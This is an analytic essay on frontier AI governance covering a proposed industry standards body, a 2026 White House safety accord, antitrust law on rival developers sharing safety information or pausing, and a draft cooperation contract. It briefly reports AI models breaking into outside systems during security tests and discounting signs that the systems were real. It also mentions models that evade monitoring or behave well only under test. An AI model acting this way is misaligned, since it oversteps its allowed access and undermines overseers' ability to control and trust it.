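Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly proposed an AI standards body on 14 July. He wanted it to be American-led and to take the place of a new federal agency, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traced the three companies' plan to that proposal.

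The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan, so the details may have changed.

The companies first wanted the government involved. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, recounted that the White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, links the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three developers to agree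 on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

As 李 describes the plan, SAFA would have four main jobs. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and set qualifications for independent auditors.

All four concern process, and each could be fairly easy to check if well drafted. If a rule gave developers ten days to report a serious incident, for example, an auditor could compare two dates. Completeness would be harder to judge, as it was with the reports in the drug contract, because the developer would first decide which incidents counted as serious.

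The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted to add tests, but nobody had decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

#### What the comparison with FINRA leaves out

The companies' model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the industry. That power depends on the government. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker that dislikes a ruling can't simply resign and carry on trading. A federal agency also supervises FINRA's rules.

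SAFA would have no such backing under the reported plan, but it could still bind its members by contract. If developers signed rules that allowed SAFA to inspect records, publish its findings or charge a penalty, a court could probably enforce them much as it enforces the rules of other private associations. But a developer could refuse to join, or could leave once a ruling became burdensome, unless the rules deterred it from leaving. Stan noted that SAFA's enforcement powers had not been set out.

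SAFA's membership was also undecided. The working group did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or the many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. They could be included later if their models reached a capability threshold set by SAFA. Some people in the industry worried that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for some competitors, especially developers of open models, to help set the standards. Another sceptic, who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to respond to public concern.

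The group had discussed candidates to run SAFA, including Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The group had not yet contacted some people on the list. The reports do not cover who would appoint these leaders, who would pay them, or whether the three founding companies could overrule them, so readers cannot judge from them how independent SAFA would be.

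### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. Trump posted the text on Truth Social the same day, so anyone can read it, unlike the Forum's agreement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" in *AISN #83*, while Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

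Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists four layers in the accord: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies would implement robust internal controls and partner with an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls were working. They would also establish a board committee to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

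These four verbs describe steps that an outsider could mostly verify, for example by checking whether a company has hired an auditor or whether board minutes show that a committee met. The adjectives are much less precise. A court would have as much trouble deciding whether a company's controls were "robust" as deciding whether a widget was in "excellent condition". "Independent" could also mean several things, since the accounts of the accord do not explain who chooses the auditor or what would disqualify one.

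Duball reports that the controls should also "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of a model, which is another process duty. Oversight staff should have enough authority to "ensure models do not hack or access technical systems" in unintended ways (Duball's article prints "intended", evidently a slip). The word "ensure" suggests a required result, and a company can give its staff all the authority they ask for and still fail to stop a model from breaking into a system. In a recent security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

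The accord is mainly about review and contains little about sharing. As reported, the auditors' findings go to a company's own board, and none of the four steps requires the company to tell the other five signatories what went wrong. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. American courts generally will not enforce a promise if the parties made clear that they did not intend it to be legally binding, and the word "voluntary" would make a lawsuit between signatories very difficult. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested an oversight committee of about ten people. Neither Duball nor Rugaber and colleagues report that the committee could punish a company.

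The accord could gain legal force later if a statute, a government purchasing contract or SAFA's membership rules referred to it. SIGA's non-binding term sheet became important in court only because later contracts referred to it. The signatories allowed for a statute when they wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Critics doubt that voluntary steps will be enough in the meantime. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued for legal liability and regulation that would change the competitive race itself.

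The White House has a separate, voluntary framework for vetting models before release, which it reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August 2026. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration planned to show the details only to a select group of companies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a participating developer must hand over or what happens if its model does badly.

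### Sorting the commitments

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take part in the Forum, the plan for SAFA and the accord. Meta belongs to the Forum and signed the accord, xAI and Nvidia signed only the accord, and Amazon and Microsoft belong only to the Forum. No Chinese developer is in any of the three. The table separates the actions each arrangement calls for from the outcomes it calls for. Where an arrangement's text is not public, the entry on its legal force is inferred from what the companies and journalists have disclosed.

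| Commitment | Process duty or outcome promise | Legally binding? | Known sanction | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum members share vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Process | Apparently not, since sharing is voluntary | None announced | No |
| Forum members respect the "legal protections" for shared information | Process | Probably, but the terms are unknown | Unknown | No |
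| OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access for testing in 2025 | Process | Unknown | Loss of access in return | Findings only |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hold talks on safety | Process | No binding commitment disclosed | Any of them can leave | No |
| SAFA sets rules for testing, incident reports and auditors | Process | Undecided | Powers not set out | No |
| Accord signatories implement controls, hire an outside auditor and establish a board committee | Process | No | None, though Trump called it "morally binding" | Yes |
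| Accord signatories' staff "ensure" that models do not hack | Outcome, through a duty to give staff authority | No | None, as above | Yes |
| Developers submit models for White House vetting | Process | No, since participation is optional | Unknown | No |

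## Sharing information between direct competitors

Pharmacopeia could make compounds and Bristol-Myers Squibb could turn one into a drug, so neither had much to fear from the other as a competitor. But frontier AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. A rival can use what it learns to win those customers, even if it never passes on a secret. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell each other, and limits their agreements even more strictly.

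### How rivals have limited what they share

Direct competitors often limit the scope of a joint project so that they need to share less. Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, studied research alliances involving electronics and telecommunications equipment companies. In some alliances, the partners also made or marketed products together. Direct competitors tended to choose research-only alliances, which kept their production methods and customer relationships out of the collaboration.

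The sanctions behind these alliances came from a contract or joint ownership of a new company. Oxley and Sampson argue that even joint ownership may not protect rivals well enough for them to share extensively. In braiding, by contrast, early sharing makes later sharing safer. The study measured what the alliances covered, not how openly their engineers talked, so rivals may still share a great deal within a narrow project.

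Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chipmakers founded in 1987, narrowed its focus over time. The federal government contributed about $100 million a year, and the members roughly matched it. Members also lent engineers, and IBM and AT&T supplied manufacturing processes for memory chips. But members did not want to reveal their best production methods to one another. *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) describes how the consortium shifted to helping the companies that supplied chipmaking equipment. Better equipment helped every member without revealing how any of them made its chips.

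A company that left Sematech lost access to the results. This was a weak sanction for a member that thought the results were worth less than its dues, and Micron, LSI Logic and Harris all left in the early 1990s.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, compared Sematech's members with other American chip companies. They estimated that Sematech led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 percent. They took this as evidence that members had stopped duplicating one another's work. Spending figures alone can't show whether the members learned as much as before.

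The same doubt would apply to shared safety testing. Suppose two AI developers each independently find 60 percent of the flaws in a type of model. If they pool their results, they find 84 percent. But if each relies on the other and cuts its own testing until it finds only 35 percent, together they find about 58 percent, less than the 60 percent each originally found alone.

American nuclear operators shared much more with each other than the chipmakers did. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Operators also report equipment failures and mistakes so that other plants can avoid them. INPO keeps the inspection reports from the public, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the nuclear regulator withhold reports that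 INPO had given it voluntarily.

Several sanctions back these reviews. Chief executives learn one another's grades, a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs, and the regulator can close a plant. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how INPO's criticism had not brought enough change at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The regulator shut the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the company's management was failing, and its two top executives soon left.

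INPO is encouraging evidence that peer review can work, but weaker evidence that it can work between rivals. Most of its founding members were regional monopolies, so an operator that admitted a fault did not lose customers to the company that heard the admission. They also had a strong common interest in preventing accidents, since another serious one anywhere could have closed all their plants. AI developers may have a similar common interest, but they have much more to lose commercially by being candid.

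### When American law forbids an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade", so a court first asks whether there was an agreement. An arrangement between two companies to exchange information counts as one, but a company's independent decision to publish its test results or delay a product does not. The exchange can also be evidence of a hidden agreement on something else, such as prices.

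The court then decides how closely to examine the agreement. Some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal *per se*, which means the court condemns them without hearing any justification, because they almost always harm customers. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff usually has to show harm first. If the companies then show a benefit, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved it.

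The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging information is not illegal *per se*. The danger to competition depends largely on the structure of the industry and the kind of information. If three companies dominate a market and tell one another their planned prices, each can raise its own price with little fear that the others will undercut it. If they shared planned release dates, each could similarly delay a product with little fear that the others would release first. A report that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards does not help them limit competition in this way.

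Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, concludes that joint testing, incident reports and jointly developed models probably raise no serious antitrust problem. Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks courts would probably uphold most such projects under the rule of reason. But a company has to expect an investigation or a lawsuit before a court reaches that decision. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and a private plaintiff who wins normally receives three times their damages.

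#### Notifying the government

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces this risk for joint research. Congress passed the first version in 1984, three years before Sematech began. Under the Act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. The Act's definition of a joint venture covers experiments, testing models and prototypes, and exchanging research information.

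Companies that also notify the Justice Department and the FTC, normally within 90 days of signing, limit any damages to the actual harm. They may recover legal fees if someone brings a baseless suit against them. In return, the government publishes their names and the venture's general purpose.

Suppose a developer would save $20 million through joint testing but face a 1 percent chance of being held liable for $1 billion of harm to customers. Under triple damages, that risk has an average cost of $30 million, which exceeds the savings, so the developer stays out. If notification limits damages to the actual harm, the average cost falls to $10 million and the developer joins.

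Felstead points out that the guarantee of the rule of reason applies to people "making or performing a contract". Two developers with a signed research agreement therefore have a stronger claim to the guarantee than two whose scientists only talk. A braided contract would fit this requirement well, since it sets out in writing the duties to test, report and meet.

The Act's protection does not cover exchanges of prices, costs, sales or marketing plans unless the research reasonably requires them. It also excludes agreements to divide a market and most agreements that restrict how a member sells or supplies its products. The Act would therefore not protect a clause in a research agreement that set each member's release date.

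#### The missing guidelines

Companies once had more official advice on these limits. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would normally leave alone. One covered collaborators whose combined market share was no more than 20 percent, and another covered research for which at least three independent rivals could offer a substitute. Felstead doubts that either would have helped frontier developers, which are few and large.

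The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy and no longer reflected how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented (Felstead, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, 2026). In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidance should cover. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still in progress.

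A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000, the department cleared a proposal by the Electric Power Research Institute to exchange cybersecurity information among energy companies. Such a letter offers considerable reassurance, but it does not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

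#### European law

The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it allows those that bring real benefits, pass a fair share of them to consumers, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many research agreements, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent. Competitors with a larger share have to show that their particular agreement meets the four conditions.

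According to the regulation, joint research is most likely to be useful when partners have complementary skills. Rival AI developers have similar skills, though their testers may still find different flaws. The automatic exemption does not generally cover agreements to limit output. European courts have also held that even a single exchange of sensitive commercial plans can be illegal.

### Test results and incident reports

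No American court has yet ruled on any kind of safety cooperation in this table, so the entries apply the general rules.

| Form of cooperation | Likely treatment in the United States | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing tests of released models | Rule of reason, with little risk | Adding prices or information about customers |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | Rule of reason, with little risk | Disclosing when the developer plans to release a corrected model |
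| Testing a rival's unreleased model | Rule of reason, with more uncertainty | Letting sales or product staff see the results |
| Writing a common testing standard | Usually the rule of reason | Choosing tests that keep out smaller competitors |
| Agreeing to delay a model | Possibly illegal *per se* | Limiting supply for longer than the safety problem lasts |

The safest reports contain only what another developer needs to fix its own model. If a developer finds that its model helps users make a toxin, it can tell its rivals which prompts worked and which safeguard failed without telling them that the problem has delayed the model until June.

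Unreleased models make this separation harder. As Felstead notes, a rival that tests one may be able to infer commercially sensitive information from it. The developers could reduce this risk by limiting access to a small team that works on nothing else, or to an outside tester who reports only the safety results. Using an outside tester resembles INPO's method, but each developer would learn less about how its partner behaves.

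Intel's consent order concerned a dominant supplier and its customers, so it does not establish a general duty for AI developers to share safety research with their rivals.

### Agreeing to delay a product

An agreement to delay a model carries much more legal risk because it looks like an agreement to restrict output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that the risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its rivals stop work on similar models, and all of them resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

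If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a contract to stop together, a court could treat it as illegal *per se*. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell them when to stop. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no room for discretion, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A law requiring the pause would remove the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

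A braided contract would not avoid this difficulty. Felstead observes that a pause works better if the developers commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats. The same terms help a plaintiff prove that the developers agreed to restrict output. Written duties therefore expose developers to more legal risk if they agree to a delay, although they help developers defend joint research.

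A good motive may not be a defence either. An engineers' association banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for customers.

Safety can still matter under the ruling. Developers who test each other's models can argue that customers get a better product, which benefits competition. If developers agree to slow down because the race itself is dangerous, their argument is much closer to the engineers'. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI, because the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. A company would have to risk years of litigation to find out whether a court agreed.

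On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development after Amodei's essay of 12 September, which leaders of the other three publicly supported the same day. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down on its own.

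The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not wait for a waiver. Public support for the same idea is not necessarily an agreement, which the plaintiffs will have to prove. But the suit came within a week of the essay, so fear of litigation has some basis.

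### Whether developers need an exemption

Three days before the lawsuit, Lehane said that OpenAI needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety. This is consistent with Amodei's view if Lehane meant testing and incident reports and Amodei meant the pace of development. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing legal routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

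Others think that uncertainty is already preventing useful work. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support legislation to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security projects. The International Center for Law & Economics told the agencies that the main harm is in collaborations that never happen. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits, so at least one developer considered the question unsettled.

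There is little evidence, however, of projects lost to antitrust fears. The Center's example is the 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only released ones. The Center relies on Felstead, who said only that antitrust fears might explain this limit. The companies also had an obvious commercial reason to keep unreleased models from a rival, and Oxley and Sampson's findings suggest that direct competitors would narrow such a project even without antitrust law.

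Felstead's 2025 paper proposes several remedies. Congress could exempt the exchange of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. It could also extend the research Act to safety pauses, if developers agree to them through a transparent process, for a limited time and subject to review. The agencies could issue new guidelines that protect joint safety research, or encourage developers to ask for business review letters. Guidance would be quicker than legislation, but a later administration could withdraw it, and private plaintiffs could ignore it.

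Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A later Law360 headline reads *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Leading developers do stand to gain from an agreed slowdown, which would make it easier for them to stay ahead of challengers and to spend less on the race.

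The antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another objected to letting agencies trade off competition against safety at all, since they have no expertise in doing so. The Chamber did not name its contributors or give a count, so their answers show a range of expert opinion but not how common each view is.

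#### The Senate bill

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). An early draft from the Law Reform Institute, which Felstead supported in 2025, exempted only the exchange of information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. The bill would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. The companies would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the proposed restriction, and the department would keep the notice secret.

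For both kinds of cooperation, any purpose other than reducing a listed security risk, such as help with biological weapons, theft by certain foreign powers or loss of human control over an AI system, would have to be insubstantial. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit use of that information for anything else. These conditions resemble the confidentiality duties in a braided contract, but a company that broke them would lose its antitrust protection instead of owing its partner damages.

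The bill would expressly exclude price-fixing, market division and boycotts from its exemption for sharing information. It has no similar list of exclusions for agreements to delay, which are more dangerous than sharing information. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a delay that was reasonably likely to increase security risks overall, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

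In September, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that lawmakers had folded the bill into the annual defence bill. Bloomberg reported in the same article, which Claims Journal republished, that the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year were slim.

Even if the bill became law, companies could still be sued. The exemption would be a defence, so a company would have to prove its good faith and purpose after someone had sued. Minutes, test reports and written reasons for each decision would help an honest company do this, but plaintiffs could also search them for any sign that the company had been thinking about its market share.

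## How well a braided contract would fit safety cooperation between AI developers

A braided contract between two rival AI developers could comply with antitrust law, because its enforceable duties would cover information-sharing and review, not release dates. It is less clear whether the contract would ensure that the developers are honest with each other.

A limited search found no published work that applies the theory of braiding to AI developers. Felstead comes closest, arguing that direct relationships between developers can support binding commitments and deeper collaboration than a body like the Frontier Model Forum can. Felstead lists several forms this could take, such as joint testing and shared computing power, but leaves the details of a formal agreement to later work. The draft agreement and assessment that follow are therefore inferred from the theory rather than from a real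 contract.

### A draft agreement for two developers

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, train frontier models and sell them to the same customers. They could sign an agreement with the six terms in the table. A private tribunal of technical experts would probably suit them better than a court, because it could read test records quickly and keep them out of public files.

| Term | What the other developer could see | What an arbitrator or court could check |
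|---|---|---|
| Every quarter, each developer sends the other its results from an agreed list of safety tests on all its most capable models, including failures | How thorough the testing is, and whether its own testers get similar results | Whether the report arrived on time and matches the test logs |
| Each gives notice within 72 hours of learning that a model has entered an outside system without permission or evaded monitoring | How frankly the developer explains the cause | The times of the internal alert and the notice, but not easily whether staff should have noticed sooner |
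| Three weeks before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company, each gives three of the other's safety staff access to it and answers their objections in writing | Whether the answers deal with the objections | Whether the reviewers had access for three weeks and received answers |
| Unresolved objections go to the two heads of safety and then to the two chief executives, who must meet within a week | Whether the executives understood the objection and took it seriously | The dates and minutes of the meetings |
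| Arbitrators may penalise only deliberate concealment of a listed result or incident, or use of shared information for anything except safety | Suspicious gaps in reports, or familiar methods in the other's products | Internal messages, and logs of who opened the shared files |
| Neither developer promises that a model is safe, and each decides for itself when to release | Whether the other releases a model despite serious objections | Nothing, because a bad result is not a breach |

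The contract has to set a fixed list of tests because a developer worried about a result could otherwise skip the test. A joint committee could add tests by unanimous vote as the models change. Both developers would have to keep their test logs for several years and open them to the arbitrators in a dispute. Without the logs, the arbitrators could tell that a report was late but not that it left out a bad result.

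The word "deliberate" protects an engineer who misfiles a result and later corrects the mistake. The draft also sets no charge for a late report, because a small, fixed charge might encourage lateness, as the day-care fine did.

Under the drug contract, either side of Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb's committee could block a decision. The draft doesn't let Birch's reviewers block Alder's release, because a mutual veto over products would look like an agreement to restrict output. Birch therefore can't show good faith by declining to use a veto, which is one of the signals Gilson and colleagues rely on, but it can still do so by raising only the objections its own testers believe. Even the three-week review could delay a release slightly, so the developers would be wise to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before signing.

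### Conditions that favour the contract

The main reason to consider a braided contract is that nobody can specify safety adequately in advance. A drafter could write that Alder's model "will not deceive its users", but could not tell an arbitrator how to measure deception across millions of conversations. Informed people also disagree about what counts as safe enough, and an arbitrator could not settle that disagreement by reading a contract. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees, but considers even the standard Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate".

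The draft requires developers to report their scores on a fixed test but not to promise a minimum score. A developer that owed damages for a low score would have a reason to train its model for the test, and the score would then be a weaker measure of safety.

In the theory, each partner also knows things the other does not. This condition holds here, though less clearly than in the drug contract. Alder and Birch have similar skills, so each could eventually discover many of the flaws that the other finds. But each knows how it trained its own models and how they behaved in unpublished tests, which a rival can't learn through skill alone. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in the other's models even without this knowledge.

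Rivals are also especially likely to misread each other. If Birch's reviewers object to Alder's new model, Alder has to wonder whether they are protecting the public or Birch's sales. For example, Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 quickly drew this kind of suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

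Joint review could resolve some of these suspicions faster than it does in drug research. Alder could rerun the test behind Birch's objection, often within days, whereas chemists may need months to repeat an experiment. The rerun would be weaker evidence if the model behaved well only during tests. The two developers might also agree on the result but disagree about whether the risk was acceptable, and the executives would then have to decide.

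### What a developer would lose by cheating

Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers needed each other to produce a drug. Alder and Birch have no joint product, and each can go on selling its own models if the other leaves. Both would lose the reports and reviews, which are useful but not essential.

Alder's switching cost is close to zero, even though few companies train frontier models, because Alder would not have to replace Birch. It could go back to testing alone, as it did before the contract. What Alder has learned about Birch's staff would lose its value, but that would matter little if Alder didn't need another partner.

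Alder could cheat in two main ways. It could use what it learned from reviewing Birch's model to improve its own products, or hide a result that would hurt its sales. By the condition used earlier for switching costs, it does better to cooperate if

b ≤ d[(w − u)/(1 − d) + K],

where b is again the gain from cheating, K the switching cost and d the discount factor.

If the partnership is worth 1 per quarter (w − u = 1), K is 0 and d is 0.9, the right side is 9. But the partnership could end soon, for example because one developer pulls far ahead or a new law replaces the contract. If that risk reduces d to 0.5, the right side falls to 1, and Alder would cheat for any gain above 1. A short horizon also makes switching costs less effective. A K of 10 adds 9 to the right side when d is 0.9, but only 5 when d is 0.5.

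The gain from cheating may also grow as models improve. If it starts at 0.8 and rises by 25 percent a quarter, it reaches 1 after one quarter and 1.25 after two, which is more than Alder would lose. Both developers can foresee this, so each would expect the other to cheat by then and would have less reason to be honest now.

The best reply to this objection is that safety information may also become more valuable. A warning about a model that can break into outside systems is worth more than a warning about one that writes offensive poems. If the value of the partnership also grows by 25 percent a quarter, the right side rises from 1 to about 1.67 and then keeps growing at the same rate as the temptation, so a partnership that is stable today would remain stable.

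So the question is whether honest exchange gains value as quickly as cheating does. There is no good measure of either, but the potential commercial gain is very large. Karpf notes that Anthropic was talking about a total market of $30 trillion before its share sale. A few months' lead would be worth far more than a rival's quarterly test results if it could win even a small part of that market.

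#### How large the penalty would have to be

Arbitrators could penalize cheating by awarding damages, but the damages might be too small to deter it. Assume that Alder gains 15 by hiding a result, and that if Birch finds out, Alder loses the partnership, worth 1, and pays damages. Gilson and colleagues prefer reliance damages, which here would mostly cover Birch's staff time, worth perhaps 2. Alder would then lose only about 3, so it would hide the result even if Birch were certain to find out.

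A penalty of 20 would deter Alder if the chance of discovery were at least 71 percent (15/21). If the chance were only 20 percent, the penalty would have to be 74. Both penalties would still be low-powered, because they apply only to concealment. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum whose main purpose is to punish, so the developers could not safely write a penalty of 74 into the contract.

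Reliance damages fit this setting badly. In the preliminary agreements that Gilson and colleagues discuss, the injured firm had often spent a good deal on investigating a project, so repaying it was expensive for the other side. An AI developer can do serious harm by withholding a warning from a partner that has spent almost nothing in reliance on their agreement, and it would then owe that partner very little.

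### Whether trust can keep up with the models

Warner-Lambert and Ligand had 15 months to learn about each other, and Apple and SCI had three years. Under the draft, each AI developer would send four reports a year, which might be too slow for how quickly the models change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Amodei was already worried about how fast AI had been advancing since roughly the summer. Amodei wrote in a November essay that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). By the time Birch had read Alder's first four reports, a different company might be in the lead, and most of the models in the reports might be out of date.

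Honest reports about an old model are also weak evidence that a developer will report honestly about a new one. Alder may have reported everything because it had little to gain by hiding anything. It might withhold information about a model that could win it most of the market.

But Birch would learn about people as well as models. If Alder's testers explained one failure frankly, that would be some evidence of how frankly they will explain the next. Gilson and colleagues cite work by the economist Sylvain Chassang on how partners learn when to expect cooperation. They argue that this knowledge helps a relationship survive changes that make the partner's conduct harder to interpret, because a firm that knows its partner can be patient. This would help Alder and Birch as long as the same people stayed in charge of the testing.

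The developers could also learn whether to trust each other faster. Safety tests on software are often quick to run, so they could report monthly and have twelve chances a year to judge each other instead of four. They could start with models that are already on sale, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and add unreleased ones later. Starting this way would limit what a developer could gain by cheating at first, but it would also delay the reviews of unreleased models, which matter most.

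### Harm to people outside the contract

Gilson and colleagues want firms to be free to leave an uncertain project once they have made the investments they promised. They cite *VS & A Communications Partners v. Palmer Broadcasting Partnership* (1992), a dispute over the sale of broadcasting stations. Chancellor William Allen of Delaware held that the letter of intent gave the seller real duties, including keeping the stations off the market, but left the seller free to change its mind before it agreed to sell. This freedom makes sense when the two sides bear most of the gains and losses. If the sale fails, the buyer can look for other stations.

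An AI accident could hurt millions of people who are not parties to the contract. Suppose joint testing costs Alder and Birch $20 million each per year and saves each of them $15 million, while reducing the expected harm to everyone else by $200 million. Both developers would do better by leaving, which would save them $10 million in total but raise the expected harm to everyone else by $200 million.

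Legal liability could change that decision. If courts made the developers pay for even a tenth of the harm, split equally, joint testing would save each developer another $10 million. Each would then gain $25 million from a contract that cost $20 million, and would stay. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agrees because the incentives do not line up, partly because a catastrophe could cost far more than any company can pay. A developer would ignore the harm it could not be made to pay for.

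The contract could even make the public worse off. Alder and Birch might both prefer to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, and a confidentiality term would give them an excuse to do so. Neither would sue the other for hiding it from the public. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and this danger is a good reason to doubt that it should. At the very least, the contract should let either developer report any incident to a government without its partner's permission.

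### Testing the draft against events in 2026

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

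The draft's incident term suits events like these. A private notice within 72 hours could have prompted Birch to check its own test setup, and Birch would not have needed to know anything about Alder's products. But Anthropic disclosed these incidents without any such contract, so the term would matter most for incidents that a developer would prefer to hide. It would also do nothing until the developer noticed the problem, because without monitoring there would be no alert for an arbitrator to compare with a notice.

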